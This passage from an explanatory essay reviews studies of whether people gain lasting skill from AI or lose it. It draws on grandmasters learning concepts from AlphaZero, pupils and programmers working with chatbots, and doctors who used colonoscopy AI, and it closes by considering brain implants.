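at every move they compared. The product *v · z* measures how strongly the concept is present, so a concept such as "active pieces" should score higher along the chosen line. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. They also kept as many of the entries in *v* as possible at zero, so that it would capture one idea and little else. To avoid elementary ideas, they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

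This gave them far too many concepts, some familiar to any chess player and others applicable to only one position. A fuller preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), explains how they narrowed the list. For each concept, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the right move in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained this "student" on examples of the concept, tested it on new positions, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did. At those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

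The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Gukesh Dommaraju. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, but with no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

The four players' scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Three players had 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth had 16, so these percentages work out to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. The fourth player improved by one puzzle.

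The players' comments suggest that they were doing more than copying. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a more aggressive square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural one. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later sacrifice the queen. After studying the moves, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn move was clever and how White could target the pawn. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson, but solved two of four new ones after it.

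The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control group. No other grandmasters tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or an easier second set. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another. Schut and colleagues did not test whether the players remembered the ideas months later or won more games with them. The 2023 preprint says that all four improved "notably", while the published version says more cautiously that the results "suggest" an improvement.

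At least one lesson failed, on a concept that involved giving up material and the king's safety to gain space. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson missed it in another afterwards. AlphaZero was never taught to protect the king and never formed the habit. Human players learn it early, and a few examples may not be enough to overcome it.

### Pupils and programmers who had help with their work

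Most people turn to AI to get something done rather than to learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested how this affects learning in school mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practised without AI, another used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third used a version that gave hints and held back the answers. Everyone then took a test without AI.

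KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with a plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower in the test. Pupils with a tutoring version of it solved 127 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, and their test scores matched.

A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have ranked the three groups wrongly. Pupils who had used AI, including high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch".

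The tutoring version prevented the harm but produced no detectable learning gain on the test. Its instructions also included teachers' solutions, while the plain chatbot had to work out the answers and often got them wrong. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from accuracy rather than the hints. The experiment also covered only one school and one subject, and it used a model from 2023.

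Pupils can learn more with AI's help than without it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with help from ChatGPT, help from human tutors or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help improved by 17 per cent, against 1.85 per cent for those with none. ChatGPT's help included worked solutions, and the grandmasters also saw AlphaZero's full answers, so seeing the answer does not in itself harm learning. The grandmasters had already chosen a move, so they could compare their reasoning with the program's. A pupil who just copies an answer cannot make that comparison. This fits Microsoft's review of classroom research, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), which attributes the harm to uses of AI that bypass the struggle of acquiring a skill.

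Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the trial, 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, completed tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assisted programmers finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

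The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a programmer needs to supervise an AI. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The trial was small and the quiz took place on the same day, so the results cannot show whether the slower learners would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work.

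Later research in 2026 suggests the same, though it does not yet closely replicate either trial. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

### What doctors could do after using AI

Experienced doctors have far more skill to lose than pupils or junior programmers. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that might become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video.

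*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, who compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Before, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures. After they had become used to having AI for other patients, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures. The doctors may have come to rely on AI to mark suspected growths, and looked less carefully without it. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

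A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such fall. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent of procedures before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after losing it. The difference between the first and last figures disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor had done each procedure, because the doctors who did the most procedures in the last phase had mostly found more polyps than the others from the start. The six experienced doctors stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 per cent throughout.

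The AI seems to have helped the less experienced doctors find more polyps only while they had it, without changing how well they did on their own. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last after the AI was removed. The trial was small, though, and three of those seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. It also had no group that went without AI throughout.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction of AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For experienced doctors in Norway, the figure was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A drop in the odds of 11 to 24 per cent would fit both intervals, although the studies counted different kinds of growths.

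### Taking the AI away

These experiments share a simple test. Researchers let people use an AI, take it away, and see whether they can do or explain more than before:

*learning = P(person afterwards) − P(person before)*

where P is again a measure of performance, this time for the person working alone. The problems have to be new ones, or the test will reward memory. A comparison group matters as well. Suppose a pupil scores 30 before a month of lessons and 40 after practising with a chatbot. She has learned something, but if her classmates went from 30 to 48 without one, the chatbot cost her 8 marks.

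| Who used the AI | With the AI | After losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | not tested | 13 of 52 puzzles right before, 24 of 52 after |
| Pupils, plain chatbot | 48% more practice problems solved | 17% lower test scores |
| Pupils, tutoring chatbot | 127% more practice problems solved | no difference |
| Programmers | slightly faster, perhaps by chance | 50% in the quiz, against 67% |
| Less experienced doctors, Norway | detection up from 31.9% to 39.5% | no clear change |
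| Experienced doctors, Poland | not compared | detection down from 28.4% to 22.4% |

Performance with the AI is a poor predictor of what people can do without it. The tutoring chatbot produced the largest improvement in the middle column and no measurable improvement in the last column.

An experiment can remove the human to test what the system still needs from her, as the brain implant tests do, or remove the AI to test what she has gained from it. The paralysed man in the UCLA study could not complete any trials with the robotic arm without the AI copilot, although he was the one who directed the arm to the right block. The opposite is true of a grandmaster who has learned from AlphaZero. He understands more chess than before, but AlphaZero would play just as well without him.

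Testing people without the tool measures only the benefit that stays with them when the equipment is gone. Language, methods and training stay, and so can some tools. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* gives the abacus as an example of a tool that people can internalise, and practised users can calculate on one they only imagine. Engelbart might still have objected that the test is unfair. He did not claim to raise anyone's native intelligence, and he thought the added intelligence belonged to the whole system of a person, her equipment, and the language and methods she had trained in. By that standard, it makes little sense to test the architect without his computer, and the benefits that depend on it still count.

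The objection is stronger for a full merger, so planting mistakes while the connection is on would still be the better test for Joan. Taking the AI away still works as a test for someone who uses it on a screen or through an implant that only passes on its advice.

### When people can't learn it, or needn't

Some of a machine's strengths can't be taught to people. Schut and colleagues distinguish AlphaZero's raw computing power from its new knowledge and its new ways of using old knowledge, and they tried to teach only the last two. A grandmaster can learn that a pawn move weakens the king, but not how to examine thousands of positions a second. If an AI's conclusion depends on that much calculation, a person can learn at most a rule of thumb that is often right.

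The researchers also made success more likely by choosing grandmasters as pupils. They hoped the new concepts would lie just beyond what the grandmasters already knew, so that a few examples would be enough. An ordinary club player would need years of lessons first, and by then the AI might have advanced further. Even the grandmasters each spent a good deal of time on only three or four concepts, and taking that much time would slow down a firm racing its rivals.

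Substitution is often the sensible choice anyway. A patient wants the doctor to find the polyp, and doesn't much care whether she has become a better observer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of the evidence, reports that many randomised trials found better detection with AI, although nobody has yet shown that it saves lives. Suppose AI raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on and lowers the doctor's own detection rate by 6 points when it is off. If *a* is the share of examinations with AI, patients as a whole gain when:

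*8a > 6(1 − a)*

which is true whenever doctors have the AI for more than 43 per cent of examinations. A hospital that used it for nearly everyone could accept quite a lot of deskilling. It would still need a few doctors who could recognise when the AI had gone wrong, and they would have to practise without it.

Carter and Nielsen accept that machines may one day exceed people at most or all mental tasks, but they think there is still pleasure and value in learning to play chess or Go well. That gives someone a reason to want understanding for herself even where substitution works better, but it doesn't give an employer a reason to wait while she acquires it.

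### Lessons for an implant

Engineers who design implants want answers to arrive quickly and with little effort, which may be the wrong aim for learning. A pupil with a chatbot has to type a question and read the reply, and she still learns too little. If an implant supplied the answer as soon as she noticed the problem, she would have even less reason to think about it. An implant meant to augment her thinking would probably wait until she had formed her own answer, then show her where the AI's reasoning differed, much as the grandmasters compared their moves with AlphaZero's. It would also have to mark which thoughts came from the AI, since she can't compare two answers if she thinks both are hers.

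An implant could also help without supplying any answers. Erler and Müller write that a brain-computer interface might improve attention by stimulating the brain directly or by alerting the user when her mind wanders. With the alert, she would still have to concentrate herself, and she might in time learn to notice the lapse without it. They also describe a proposal for an AI that would question people about moral decisions, as Socrates did, to make them think harder instead of telling them what to do. Neither the alert nor the Socratic AI has been tested in a trial like the one Bastani's pupils took part in, and those pupils' results suggest that a tutor that looks helpful may teach nothing extra.

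Users could find out what they had learned by switching the implant off from time to time. An afternoon without it each month would be reasonable for a healthy person who had bought one to keep up at work. It would be cruel to ask the same of Bradford Smith, who can't speak and relies on his implant to type, but he could keep the implant on and write some of his messages without Grok.

Everyone in these experiments learned through their eyes and ears, at the usual human pace, over periods from about an hour to a few years, rather than having knowledge written into their brains. An implant that strengthened memory or added working brain tissue might let people learn things they couldn't learn from a screen. It might equally give them a strong but mistaken sense of having understood, as an ordinary chatbot did for the pupils in Turkey.
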